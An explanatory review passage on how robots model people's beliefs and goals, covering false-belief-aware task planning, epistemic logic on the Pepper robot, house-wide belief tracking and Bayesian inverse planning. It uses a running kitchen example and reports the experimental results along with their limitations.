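The original HATP/EHDA assumed that everyone immediately knows about every action, even one that takes place in another room. Favier and colleagues replaced this assumption. In their version, the designer divides the environment into places, assigns each fact to a place, and labels it as either observable or inferable. After each action that the planner considers, it updates the person's beliefs in two passes:

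1. **Inference.** If the person performed the action, or was in the same place as the robot immediately before or after the robot performed it, the person learns all of its effects.
2. **Observation.** The person then learns the true value of every observable fact that belongs to the place where the person now is.

All other beliefs stay as they were, unless the robot tells the person something.

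The planner corrects only relevant false beliefs. To find them, it compares the actions the person might take next given their beliefs with those they might take given the truth. A false belief is relevant if the possible actions differ, or if an action would have different effects in the two cases. The planner then searches for the smallest set of facts it can communicate so that the remaining false beliefs make no difference to the person's next action. It tries each fact alone, then pairs, and so on.

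Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2023), in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, work through an example in which a person and a robot cook pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove, and the person has to fetch the pasta from the next room and pour it into the pot. Either of them can add the salt. The robot also has to clean the counter, which is not part of the shared task. Whether the stove is on is observable, while the salt and the cleanliness of the counter are inferable. Putting Ana in the person's role, the plan has three branches:

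- Ana adds the salt before she leaves, and sees the robot turn on the stove. The robot cleans the counter while she is away. She comes back with a false belief about the counter, but it doesn't affect what she does next, so the robot says nothing.
- Ana leaves at once, and the robot turns on the stove and adds the salt. When she returns, she can see that the stove is on. But she would probably salt the water again, so the robot tells her about the salt.
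- Ana leaves at once, and the robot turns on the stove but waits until she is back to add the salt. She sees it do so and needs no explanation.

Delaying an action is useful where speech would be a burden, such as in a noisy room. The planner considers a delay only when the problem comes from a false belief about a single inferable fact, and the robot caused that belief by acting unseen. In their experiments, Favier and colleagues kept a delay only if it didn't make the person wait.

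The 2023 planner found a valid plan for all 1,536 generated test problems, which were divided equally between cooking pasta, packing boxes and maintaining a car. The original HATP/EHDA succeeded on 18.7%. When the robot could correct false beliefs only by speaking, 72.6% of the plans included communication, and this fell to 68.1% when it could also delay actions. At least 87.5% of the problems involved a false belief, so the robot often stayed silent about one, either because it was irrelevant or because the person would notice the truth unaided.

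The gap between the two planners is a poor measure of how often the older one would fail in a kitchen, because the experimenters gave the person a false belief at the outset in 87.5% of the problems. The original planner solved all the others. In similar tests in 2022, about a fifth of its failures were deadlocks. For example, the simulated person might wait for the robot to add salt that was already in the pot. In all these tests, the person was the planner's own model of a person, so the results show that the plans are consistent with that model, but not that people would behave as it predicts.

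Dividing the environment into places causes a problem with Ana's mug, because the dishwasher and the table are both in the kitchen. If the designer labels the mug's location as observable, the planner will record that Ana knows where it is as soon as she walks in, even though the dishwasher is closed. To avoid this, the designer has to label the location as inferable. Favier and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a person wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen. Going into the kitchen and not finding it will not correct the belief in the planner's model, because the planner has no symbol for the pasta's absence. Similarly, the planner would still represent Ana as believing that the mug was on the table after she saw that the table was empty.

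### Possible worlds in the kitchen

The planner of Favier and colleagues can represent a person as right or wrong about a fact, but it can't represent the person being unsure or what the person thinks the robot believes. Dynamic epistemic logic, a formal theory of how events change knowledge and belief, can represent both. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* uses it to formalise the Sally-Anne task and a second-order task, and Dissing and Bolander then implemented it on a robot.

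The logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. In each world, every fact is either true or false. Arrows labelled with the agents' names connect the worlds. Ana's arrows lead from each world to the worlds she would consider possible if she were in it. She believes a statement if it is true in every world her arrows lead to from the actual world.

When somebody acts, the robot makes two copies of every world and applies the action's effects to only one of them. For agents who witnessed the action, arrows from the changed copies lead to changed copies, while for everyone else they lead to the unchanged copies, where nothing has happened. Agents count as witnesses if they can see whoever is acting or if the action changes what they can see, as when somebody leaves the room. The robot then discards any world that cannot be reached from the actual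 world by following arrows.

In Ana's kitchen, with the robot as the second agent, the update runs as follows:

1. **At the start** there is one world. The mug is on the table, and Ana and the robot can see each other. Each has an arrow from this world back to itself, because neither considers anything else possible.
2. **Ana leaves.** This changes what both of them can see, so both count as witnesses. The robot makes two copies, but no arrow leads from the new one to the old one, so it discards the old one. There is still one world, in which the mug is on the table and the two can't see each other.
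3. **The robot puts the mug in the dishwasher.** It makes two copies again. In *w*₁ the mug is still on the table. In *w*₂, now the actual world, the mug is in the dishwasher. The robot witnessed the move, so its arrow from *w*₂ leads back to *w*₂. Ana did not, so hers leads to *w*₁. Within *w*₁, both have arrows that lead back to *w*₁.

To find out where Ana thinks the mug is, the robot follows her arrow from *w*₂ to *w*₁ and finds the mug on the table. Its own arrow stays in *w*₂, where the mug is in the dishwasher. It can also work out where Ana thinks *the robot* believes the mug to be. It follows her arrow to *w*₁ and then its own, which stays in *w*₁, so the answer is again the table. In the notation of the logic, where B means "believes":

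B<sub>Ana</sub> B<sub>robot</sub> On(mug, table)

Her request to "bring me the mug from the table" is based on this second-order belief, and the robot can now interpret the request correctly. The robot needed no special rule for second-order beliefs, and it can follow longer chains of arrows in the same way.

Dissing and Bolander tested a humanoid robot, Pepper, that watched people move coloured cubes between lidded boxes. Two cameras stood on tripods beside it, and each cube and box had a printed marker. Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne in 25 trials, and Pepper identified the false belief correctly every time. In most trials, though, the cameras missed at least one action, usually because a participant moved a cube too fast and blurred its marker, and the participants had to repeat it. The perfect score therefore shows how well the robot reasoned once it had the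 correct sequence of events, but a household robot would rarely have the chance to see a missed action again.

Pepper also passed a second-order task that its programmers had not built it to solve. Person A leaves, B moves a cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back to box 1. A then returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. Both A and B now correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. Pepper's final model contained four worlds.

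In a simple demonstration of how this could help someone, a person told Pepper which cube they had come to collect, and Pepper gave the cube's location only if the person had a false belief about it. Pepper could also respond without a request, telling someone where a cube was if they reached for a box they wrongly believed contained it.

The logic in this form has trouble when a person discovers a mistake. When Ana reaches the table and sees no mug, she can rule out *w*₁, the only world she considered possible. With no worlds left, she would count as believing every statement, since no world remains in which a statement could be false. Dissing and Bolander acknowledge that standard models can't handle recovery from false beliefs. They propose using models that rank worlds by plausibility, so that a person whose first assumption turns out to be wrong can fall back on the next most plausible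 world.

### When the absent partner can guess

If Ana leaves in the middle of a job with the robot, she will expect it to carry on, so she will not necessarily assume that everything stays as she left it. She may not know exactly what the robot has done, but she can narrow down the possibilities. Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), in *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, combine HATP/EHDA with possible worlds to represent these expectations.

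In the main example, a person and a robot sort cubes from two tables into two opaque boxes on the main table. Cubes from the same table must go into the same box, but the person and robot can choose which box. The person goes to the other table for a white cube, leaving the robot with a red one.

By the time the person has picked up the white cube, the planner keeps track of four places where the person might expect the red cube to be: still on the table, in the robot's hand, in box 1, or in box 2. The robot has in fact put it in box 1. When the person returns and sees that the red cube is neither on the table nor in the robot's hand, only the two boxes remain possible. The person knows that the robot has put the red cube away but not where, so they can't tell which box the white cube should go in. The person can ask, or the robot can mention that box 2 is empty.

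With a third cube, the robot can also hold the yellow cube until the person returns and then put it in box 1. The person knows that cubes from the same table belong together, so this also shows where the red one is. The earlier planner would treat the same situation as a false belief and have the robot speak as soon as the person came back.

If the robot has *m* options at each step and can take up to *K* actions unseen, the number of action sequences the person might imagine grows as *m*<sup>*K*</sup>. With two cubes, transparent boxes and two unseen actions, the planner took about 9 seconds. With three cubes and opaque boxes, it took about 16 minutes for two unseen actions and three and a half hours for four. The planner runs before the task begins, so nobody has to wait for it, but the designer must know in advance roughly how long the person will be away. Shekhar and colleagues present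 the method as suited to short face-to-face interactions. Their tests covered only planning, although the group had tested an earlier planner that lacked this kind of reasoning with users.

### Tracking beliefs across a whole house

Pepper needed two fixed cameras and a printed marker on every cube. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, tracked a person's beliefs about object locations across several rooms, using only the colour and depth camera on a moving robot. They did not use markers or logical rules about actions. The robot keeps two maps of the house, one for its own beliefs and one for the person's, and updates them as follows:

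1. Off-the-shelf neural networks find objects and people in the camera image, and the depth data give their positions. The robot updates its own map.
2. When the robot sees the person, it estimates which way they are looking from the orientation of their shoulders and hips, because head direction is unreliable from across a room.
3. If it lost sight of the person for a while, it assumes that they took a plausible route between the two sightings.
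4. At each point on that route, it works out which objects in its own map were in the person's field of view and not behind a wall. It copies the locations of these objects to the person's map.

Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated household. A person leaves a tidy house, and most of the objects move while they are out. When they return, they walk through the rooms with the robot following. The simulation provides the person's actual belief about where every object is, so the researchers could measure the error in the robot's estimate of those beliefs. They matched each object in the robot's estimate with any object of the same kind in the person's actual beliefs, choosing the matches that minimized the total distance, and used the average distance per object as the error.

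The mean error was about 0.36 metres per object. That is well below the error in the person's own beliefs about the house, and part of it came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing moved. Replacing the robot's perception with perfect information made no real difference. Neither did leaving out the estimate of the person's route, which isn't surprising, since the robot was following the person and seldom had much of a route to guess. The mean can also hide a serious mistake about the object Ana is looking for. If the robot is exactly right about nine objects and 3.6 metres out on the tenth, the mean error is 0.36 metres.

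The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same method as the robot. Real people overlook things, so the error would probably be larger with them. Kolb and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real mobile robot called Stretch. It could maintain a map, detect a person and infer their beliefs, but they reported no accuracy for this demonstration.

After walking through a rearranged house, a person may still be wrong about where dozens of objects are. Favier and colleagues' planner would choose what to mention by checking how each false belief affects the person's next action, which requires a model of the task. Kolb and colleagues instead used a language model small enough to run locally. The robot gives it an activity, such as washing the dishes or making a sandwich, and a list of objects that are far from where the person probably expects them.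 The language model then selects which ones to mention.

The researchers compared several methods of selecting the objects relevant to an activity. They tested the methods on nine activities, using their own list of which objects matter for each. Precision is the proportion of selected objects that were relevant, and recall is the proportion of relevant objects that the method selected.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
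|---|---|---|
| Language model, all objects at once, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Language model, one object at a time, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Language model, one object at a time, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Smaller text-classification model | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to mind a missing recommendation less than an irrelevant one. About three in four of the robot's remarks would then be useful, but it would fail to mention more than half of the objects the person needed to know about. That may be the right compromise for a forgotten coffee mug, but it would be a poor one for warning an industrial worker about hazardous objects, which is another use the paper suggests.

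### What the designers write in advance

These systems all rely on a fixed human model. The table compares the main assumptions.

| | Extended HATP/EHDA | Epistemic planner | Pepper and the cubes | House-wide tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the person takes something in | Whenever they are in the same place | When they are at the same table and attending to it | When they are in the room | When it is in view and not behind a wall |
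| Who sets the goal | The designer, before planning | The designer, before planning | The person, by naming a cube or reaching for a box | The researchers, by naming an activity |
| What the designer supplies | Task networks for robot and person | The same, and the person knows the robot's actions and tasks | A list of events: moving cubes, entering, leaving | A map of the objects, and notice when any arrive or leave |
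| The robot's own knowledge | Always correct | Always correct | Assumed complete | Can be wrong |

The assumption about perception affects every estimate. To know what happened, a person who is present and looking must also notice the action and understand it. Like Leonardo's filter, each of these systems could count the mug's move as seen when Ana walks past the door absorbed in her phone call. Or she may see the robot pour something into the coffee machine without realising that it is descaling fluid, not water. The inference rule in HATP/EHDA would assume she knows the correct effect, because it treats witnesses as knowing every effect the designer specified for an action.

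The planners also require the person and the robot to agree on a goal. If Ana decides during her phone call to skip breakfast, the planner will keep predicting the actions of someone who wants it. Even with a common goal, the person and the robot may disagree about how to reach it. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) combines epistemic logic with a stored encoding of plans so that agents can identify where their beliefs about feasible plans differ.

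The action library also limits the planners. HATP/EHDA can only predict actions that its designer included in the person's task network. If Ana always warms her cup with hot water before making coffee, but the network doesn't include that action, the planner has no branch for it. House-wide tracking avoids this problem because it doesn't predict actions, but it also can't determine whether a false belief will change what she does.

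None of the four systems learns from Ana that its assumptions about her are wrong. Kolb and colleagues suggest that a robot could assign a degree of confidence to whether a person saw an object, instead of judging yes or no, and adjust it to the individual using data on where that person looks. This would make the human model adaptive at level (b). Kolb and colleagues also point out that nobody has collected data on what people in a typical home or workplace notice. Even a fixed model would need such data to fit people in general.

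Ana's behaviour could supply some of that information. If the robot has recorded that she knows about the dishwasher and she walks to the table anyway, she probably didn't notice the move. But these four systems model a person's beliefs as changing only through what the person does, sees or hears, so they don't treat the walk as evidence of what she believed when she set out.

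## How does a robot infer goals and beliefs from ambiguous behaviour?

Ana's walk across the kitchen to the table has more than one possible explanation. She may want her mug and believe that it is still there, or she may know that it is in the dishwasher and want something else from the table. A robot that infers her belief only from what she could have seen decides what she believes before she moves. Bayesian theory of mind instead uses the walk as evidence to infer her goal and belief together.

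The method uses inverse planning, in which an observer runs a planner backwards, from actions to the goals and beliefs behind them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which reverses computer graphics by recovering a scene from an image. Their first models inferred only goals and assumed that the person knew everything about the surroundings, which made them a mathematical version of Gergely's teleological account. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added beliefs that may be uncertain or false.

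### From actions back to goals and beliefs

Let *g* be a goal, *b* a belief, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> the actions the robot has observed. The rule is

P(*g*, *b* | *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>) ∝ P(*g*, *b*) × P(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *g*, *b*) × … × P(*a*<sub>n</sub> | *g*, *b*)

The first term on the right is the prior, the probability the robot gave to this goal and belief before the person moved. Each of the other terms is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would take a particular action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot computes the right-hand side for every combination of goal and belief, then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

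In the full model, Ana's belief can change along the way. If she reaches the table and sees that it is empty, the robot computes the probability of her next action from her corrected belief. Baker and his colleagues model the person's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to represent someone who must act without seeing everything that matters. The simulated person sees whatever is in the line of sight, updates probabilities about the rest, and chooses actions that balance expected reward against effort.

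The robot also needs the action probabilities. If it assumed that people always take the best action, a single detour would rule out the true goal. Most models therefore assume noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(*a* | *g*, *b*) = exp(β *Q*(*a*, *g*, *b*)) / Σ<sub>*a*′</sub> exp(β *Q*(*a*′, *g*, *b*))

*Q* is the value of an action to someone with that goal and belief, for example the reward for getting the mug minus a penalty for the walk. The sum is over all available actions. β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best action. If one of two options is better by one unit of value, the person is *e*<sup>β</sup> times as likely to choose it as the other. A β of about 2.2 makes the odds 9 to 1, or probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

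*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that this rule is widely used and accounts for unsystematic departures from the best action. Ana's habit of taking a clean mug for her second coffee is systematic, so no single value of β can represent it unless the designer also changes the robot's model of her preferences.

### The kitchen in numbers

Suppose the robot put the mug in the dishwasher while Ana was out, and she now comes back. The numbers here are invented. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting the mug and 0.5 to her wanting the kettle. It also assigns 0.9 to her believing the mug is on the table and 0.1 to her having found out that it is in the dishwasher. If she wants the mug and believes it is on the table, she walks there with probability 0.9; otherwise, she does so with probability 0.1. Ana walks to the table.

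| Ana wants | She believes the mug is | Prior | Probability of the walk | Prior × probability | After dividing by 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mug | On the table | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.88 |
| The mug | In the dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| The kettle | On the table | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| The kettle | In the dishwasher | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The first two rows, added before rounding, give a probability of 0.89 that she wants the mug. The first and third, added the same way, give a probability of 0.98 that she holds the false belief. The robot now has good reason to tell her where the mug is.

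If she had walked somewhere else, the probability that she wanted the mug would have fallen to 0.17, and the probability that she held the false belief to 0.83. If she then said she wanted the mug, the robot would have to treat it as equally likely that she did or didn't know about the dishwasher, because only someone who knew would be likely to look for the mug anywhere but on the table. The estimates of goal and belief depend on each other, so the robot has to make them together.

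The value of β determines how much the robot learns from a single action. The walk to the table would have raised the probability that she wants the mug to only 0.72 with β = 1, but to 0.99 with β = 5.

The same calculation helps with the phone call, when Ana walked past the door facing the robot as it moved the mug but may not have noticed the move. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to her having noticed and 0.1 to her having a false belief. If she then walks to the table, the probability of the false belief rises to 0.36 and the probability that she wants the mug rises to 0.64, which is enough for the robot to ask what she is looking for. A line-of-sight filter that records her as knowing about the move in effect sets the probability of the false belief to zero. Because the rule multiplies by the prior, no later action could raise it.

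The example also assumes that Ana wants either the mug or the kettle, so a walk to the table to fetch the newspaper counts as evidence for the mug. If the designer adds a third possibility, "something else", with a prior of 0.2 and a 0.5 probability of producing the walk, and lowers the priors of mug and kettle to 0.4 each, the probability that she wants the mug is 0.70 instead of 0.89.

### What the experiments with people tested

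Baker and his co-authors developed the model to explain how people understand one another. In their best-known experiment, a student leaves an office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it, looks round a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and had hoped to find that truck behind the building. An observer who considered only the trucks present could not reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck never appears.

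Sixteen adults watched animations like this one and rated what the student wanted and had believed at the start. The model's estimates correlated with their average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a version of the model in which the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.11.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, also tested a simple model based on movement cues, such as whether the student was heading towards a truck. It predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77 against 0.78) but did much worse on desires (0.62 against 0.91). It also needed new weights for each experiment. In a second study, 176 people saw still pictures of the path someone had taken to look for a favourite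 food cart, and inferred where three carts stood, though only the person in the picture could see them. The full model correlated with their answers at 0.91 and the movement cues at 0.61. If Ana looks into a cupboard and goes straight to the next one, a robot could infer in the same way that what she wanted was probably not in the first.

These results show that the model's inferences match those of human onlookers, but not that it can infer what people actually want and believe, because the figures on the screen had no minds. A robot has to be right about Ana, and onlookers can be wrong about her. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan close to optimally when they walk towards food, but that observers may also assume rationality in situations where people plan badly, and a robot that closely copied human judgment would make the same mistake.

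### Does she want help?

A robot may annoy a person by helping, even when it has identified their goal correctly. *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2017) criticised two common assumptions: that everything a person does serves a goal the robot knows about, and that people always accept help. A person may look at a pair of glasses without wanting them, or may want them but not trust the robot to pick them up.

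Their architecture tracks every action the person might be carrying out and estimates which of six states each action is in: not ready, ready, in progress, help needed, done or aborted. It uses a hidden Markov model, which represents a process that moves between unobservable states and produces observable signals that depend on the current state. The robot uses four signals for each action: whether its preconditions hold, whether the person is doing something relevant to it, whether its effects have appeared, and whether the person has reacted to the robot with approval or disapproval.

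If Ana can't get at the mug and is doing nothing related to it, the robot classes the action "take the mug" as not ready. When she starts searching the table, the state changes to in progress. If she keeps searching without success, it changes to help needed, and the robot offers to fetch the mug. If she declines and turns to something unrelated, the robot classes the action as aborted and concludes that it had misread her intention. If she declines but keeps searching, the action returns to in progress, because she apparently wants to find the mug herself.

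A planner receives the estimated states of all the actions and chooses what the robot does. The person's disapproval counts as a negative reward, so the robot offers help only when it is fairly sure the person wants it. Approval counts as a positive reward. Görür and colleagues intended the robot to learn from these reactions which kinds of help a particular person accepts, which would have made part of its human model adaptive.

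Görür and colleagues' hidden Markov model estimated the states with 94% accuracy, but they tested it on 100 sequences of signals generated by the same model. This shows only that the model is consistent with itself. They left it to future tests with human data to check whether people's frowns and glances fit its probabilities.

### The same walk with opposite meanings

Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, put the model of Baker and his co-authors on a Pepper robot. They adapted an experiment in which 18-month-old infants could help an adult who held a false belief. One person, the searcher, puts a red ball into one of two boxes. A second person, the tricker, moves it to the other box. The searcher then walks to the first box. There are two conditions:

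- **False belief.** The searcher is out of the room during the move. Someone who walks to the first box probably wants the ball and thinks it is still there, so the robot should point to the other box.
- **True belief.** The searcher stays and watches the move. Someone who then walks to the empty box probably doesn't want the ball, so the robot should say that it understands this.

The final walk is the same in both cases, so the robot can interpret it only by considering what the searcher believes. This makes the task a better test of joint inference than a standard Sally-Anne task, where the observer already knows what Sally is looking for.

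Hellou and colleagues first simulated 500 sequences, each with eight trips by the searcher to a box. They varied how often the searcher was absent during the move and how often the searcher wanted the ball. At every rate tested, the model inferred false beliefs about as often as the searcher held them. It also inferred preferences at close to the true rate while the searcher stood next to a box. Across all positions in the room, however, it inferred interest in the ball less than 40% of the time, though the true figure was 50%. The model tended to treat a searcher in the middle of the room, who had not yet shown a preference, as uninterested in the ball.

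Comparing overall rates is a weak test, because a model that inferred a false belief in exactly the wrong half of the trials would also get 50%. The demonstration with the real robot gives more direct evidence, but it consisted of two actors playing through the two conditions. Pepper recognised their faces, followed the ball and the specially marked boxes, and responded correctly both times. Hellou and colleagues planned user studies.

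The true-belief condition also depends on a short list of goals, in which the searcher either wants the ball or doesn't. A person who goes to the empty box to put something else in it would get the same response as one who has lost interest in the ball.

### Recognising a recipe

A robot can also recognise intentions without inverse planning, if the designer writes down what people usually do. Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2022), in *CASPER*, describe such an architecture, whose full name is Cognitive Architecture for Social Perception and Engagement in Robots. It works upwards from movements to goals:

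1. The robot describes the scene in rough terms, for example that the person is near the plate and moving towards the sink.
2. It picks the object the person is most likely attending to, favouring those that are close, that the person is approaching and that lie straight ahead.
3. A classifier turns the descriptions into movements such as walking, picking up or placing, and a second stage combines the movements into actions such as cooking or washing.
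4. The robot compares the actions with a library of plans. A plan scores higher the more of its steps the robot has seen, and lower if the person seems to have skipped some.
5. A knowledge base throws out impossible interpretations, such as putting the table in the oven.

Vinanzi and Cangelosi tested CASPER in a simulated kitchen with seven objects and three goals: breakfast, a drink and lunch. They ran five trials per goal, and the robot recognised the goal in all 15. It took an average of 42 seconds for breakfast, 54 for the drink and 82 for lunch. In a separate test, matching actions to plans took less than six microseconds per action, so the robot spent most of its time watching and interpreting the movements. Without the knowledge base it was just as accurate but slower, because it had to see more before it could decide.

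In every case the robot waited until the person had finished and then washed up. A robot that always washed up after a meal would have helped about as much without recognising any goal. The result is therefore better evidence that the robot recognised goals than that recognising them was useful.

CASPER's plan library makes recognition fast, but the robot can interpret only the plans in the library. Inverse planning derives the likely actions from a goal and the layout of the room, so it can interpret a route that nobody has listed. CASPER also doesn't represent beliefs. If Ana goes to the table for a mug that isn't there, the robot sees her approach the other objects on the table and can only look for a plan that involves them.

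### Is inverse planning too slow?

To use the Bayesian rule, the robot has to know how good each action would be for every goal and belief it considers. That can mean solving a separate planning problem for each combination, and even one such problem is hard. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, though approximate methods were sufficient for their food-truck scenarios. The robot may therefore take so long to infer why Ana is walking to the table that she gets there first.

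Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, reply that people don't work out complete plans either. They plan a few steps, act, and plan again. An observer who assumes this has to plan only as far ahead as the person does. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), works as follows:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible goal with the beginning of a plan. In the main experiments there were ten for each goal.
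2. To extend a plan, it imitates a person with limited patience. It searches for a way to the goal, stops after a randomly chosen amount of searching, and keeps the partial plan that leads to the promising state it has just reached.
3. When a new observation arrives, it raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the others.
4. It plans further only for hypotheses whose plan has run out or no longer fits the situation.
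5. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it can replace the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the noisily rational rule and plans in advance what to do in every situation for every goal. The last two columns show how often each method ranked the correct goal first after three quarters of the actions.

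| Domain | Possible goals | SIPS: start-up, then each step | Comparison: start-up, then each step | SIPS correct | Comparison correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi fetching a passenger | 3 | 13 s, 1.8 s | 2.2 s, under 0.01 s | 67% | 92% |
| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 3.3 s, 0.7 s | 3,326 s, 0.12 s | 74% | 33% |
| Blocks that spell words | 5 | 21 s, 2.5 s | 687 s, 0.27 s | 91% | 56% |
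| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 375 s, 6.6 s | 18,038 s, 0.75 s | 87% | 5% |

In the three larger domains, SIPS was ready far sooner and was much more accurate, because the comparison method was still working out good actions after an hour in the maze and five hours with the servers. A second version of the comparison method was given the paths in advance to guide its search. It ranked the correct goal first more often than SIPS in all four domains, but a live observer can't know the path beforehand.

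The reply only partly succeeds for a robot. SIPS still needed 0.7 to 6.6 seconds for each new step, because it plans as it goes. That is acceptable while Ana cooks a meal, but her hand can reach the mug in about a second. The four domains were also simulations with discrete states, so the times don't include recognising people and objects in camera images. And SIPS assumes that the person knows the state of the world, so it would have to consider many more hypotheses to handle false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) later modelled people's inferences about goals, beliefs and plans together.

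*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) saves computation in a different way, by reusing values from the previous step. It also generates possible goals from what the person does, instead of relying only on a fixed list. For example, when someone places the letter "i" on top of "n", the program generates "pink" as a word the person might be spelling, then tests that guess against later moves.

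### Plans that fail

SIPS can also recognise a goal that the person is about to miss. In one maze example, someone wants a blue gem behind two locked doors and has picked up one key, which works only once. The person opens the nearest door without first collecting the other keys, and gets stuck. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal as soon as the first door opens, because someone who wanted that gem but planned only a few steps ahead would open that door too early.

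The noisily rational rule has more trouble here. It treats every departure from the best plan as a random slip at the moment of acting, and it assumes that worse slips are less likely, so it counts an action that makes a goal unreachable as strong evidence against that goal. In the kitchen, Ana might pour the last of the milk into her coffee and then get out the flour for pancakes. A robot that assumes she plans well would conclude from the empty milk bottle that she doesn't want pancakes, while one that allows for short-sighted planning can conclude that she does and could offer to get more milk.

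Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals in ten such sequences, six of which involved poor or failed plans. The SIPS estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational method. Five people also steered the figure towards goals of their own. Three quarters of the way through, SIPS ranked the actual goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with the blocks. This tested the estimates against people's actual goals instead of onlookers' judgments, though the sample was small. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the finite set of goals as a main limitation, along with the assumption that each goal is final instead of a step towards another.

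### Cheaper action probabilities

Recent systems for live interaction often replace the planner with a faster method. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) deals with shared autonomy, in which a person steers and the machine helps once it is fairly sure of the target. Its filter estimates the target largely from the angle between each steering input and the best direction to each possible target. After its settings were tuned on 1,968 recorded cursor movements, the filter identified the correct target in 74.6% of new cases after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters. A machine that steps in after a quarter of the path would therefore help with the wrong target about one time in four, but waiting longer leaves less of the movement to help with.

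Tuning set β to 10, which suits people who steer much like those in the recordings. Someone with a tremor will deviate more, and with β fixed at 10, the filter will treat those deviations as evidence about the target.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model for tasks in which no simple angle can replace the planner. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces, and each knows only what it should look like from their own side. For every view the person might have been given, the language model lists actions that would make sense, then rates how well the person's actual moves fit them. These ratings replace the action probabilities in Bayes' rule. A separate program checks that the robot's own moves are physically possible.

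In a pilot study with five graduate students, the complete system needed fewer steps than either the same system without the inference about the person's view or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Five people are too few to estimate the size of the advantage. With the noisily rational rule, a designer can work out why one action is nine times as likely as another. A language model's ratings can't be derived this way, so the designer has to check them against what people do before relying on them as probabilities.

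### Making the behaviour less ambiguous

With all these methods, the robot waits for the person to do something informative, but it can also act to make that happen sooner. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that looks for points in a task where people with different goals would act differently. If Ana is making either tea or coffee, her choice between the tea caddy and the coffee jar is much stronger evidence of her goal than her filling the kettle. The robot gives equal weight to every valid way of reaching a goal, without assuming that she works efficiently, and calculates how likely her latest action is among them.

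*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who switch goals in the middle of a task. The robot chooses its own actions so that the person's actions reveal their goal sooner. It takes on actions that serve many of the possible goals, which leaves the person with those that serve only a few. For example, the robot would fill the kettle, so that Ana's next move is to reach for the tea or the coffee. The robot doesn't have to interrupt her with a question, and its action is useful whichever drink she wants.

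## How does a robot model what people believe about the robot?

Ana is teaching the robot where to put clean dishes. She puts two blue mugs on the lower shelf and two white bowls on the upper one. Her rule is "mugs below, bowls above", but "blue below, white above" fits her demonstration equally well, and the robot can't tell which she means. The rule is obvious to Ana, so she leaves, assuming the robot has learned it. The next day she finds a white mug on the upper shelf.

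A first-order model of Ana would not have prevented this, because her false belief was about the robot, not the kitchen. Devin and Alami's supervisor, for example, tracks what a partner knows about a shared task but not what the partner thinks the robot knows. A robot with a second-order model could have worked out that Ana thought the lesson was over, compared this with its own uncertainty, and asked about white mugs before she left. Similar mistakes affect how people instruct robots and rely on them. If Ana wrongly thinks the robot can tell a full glass from an empty one, she may let it clear the table while her guests are still drinking.

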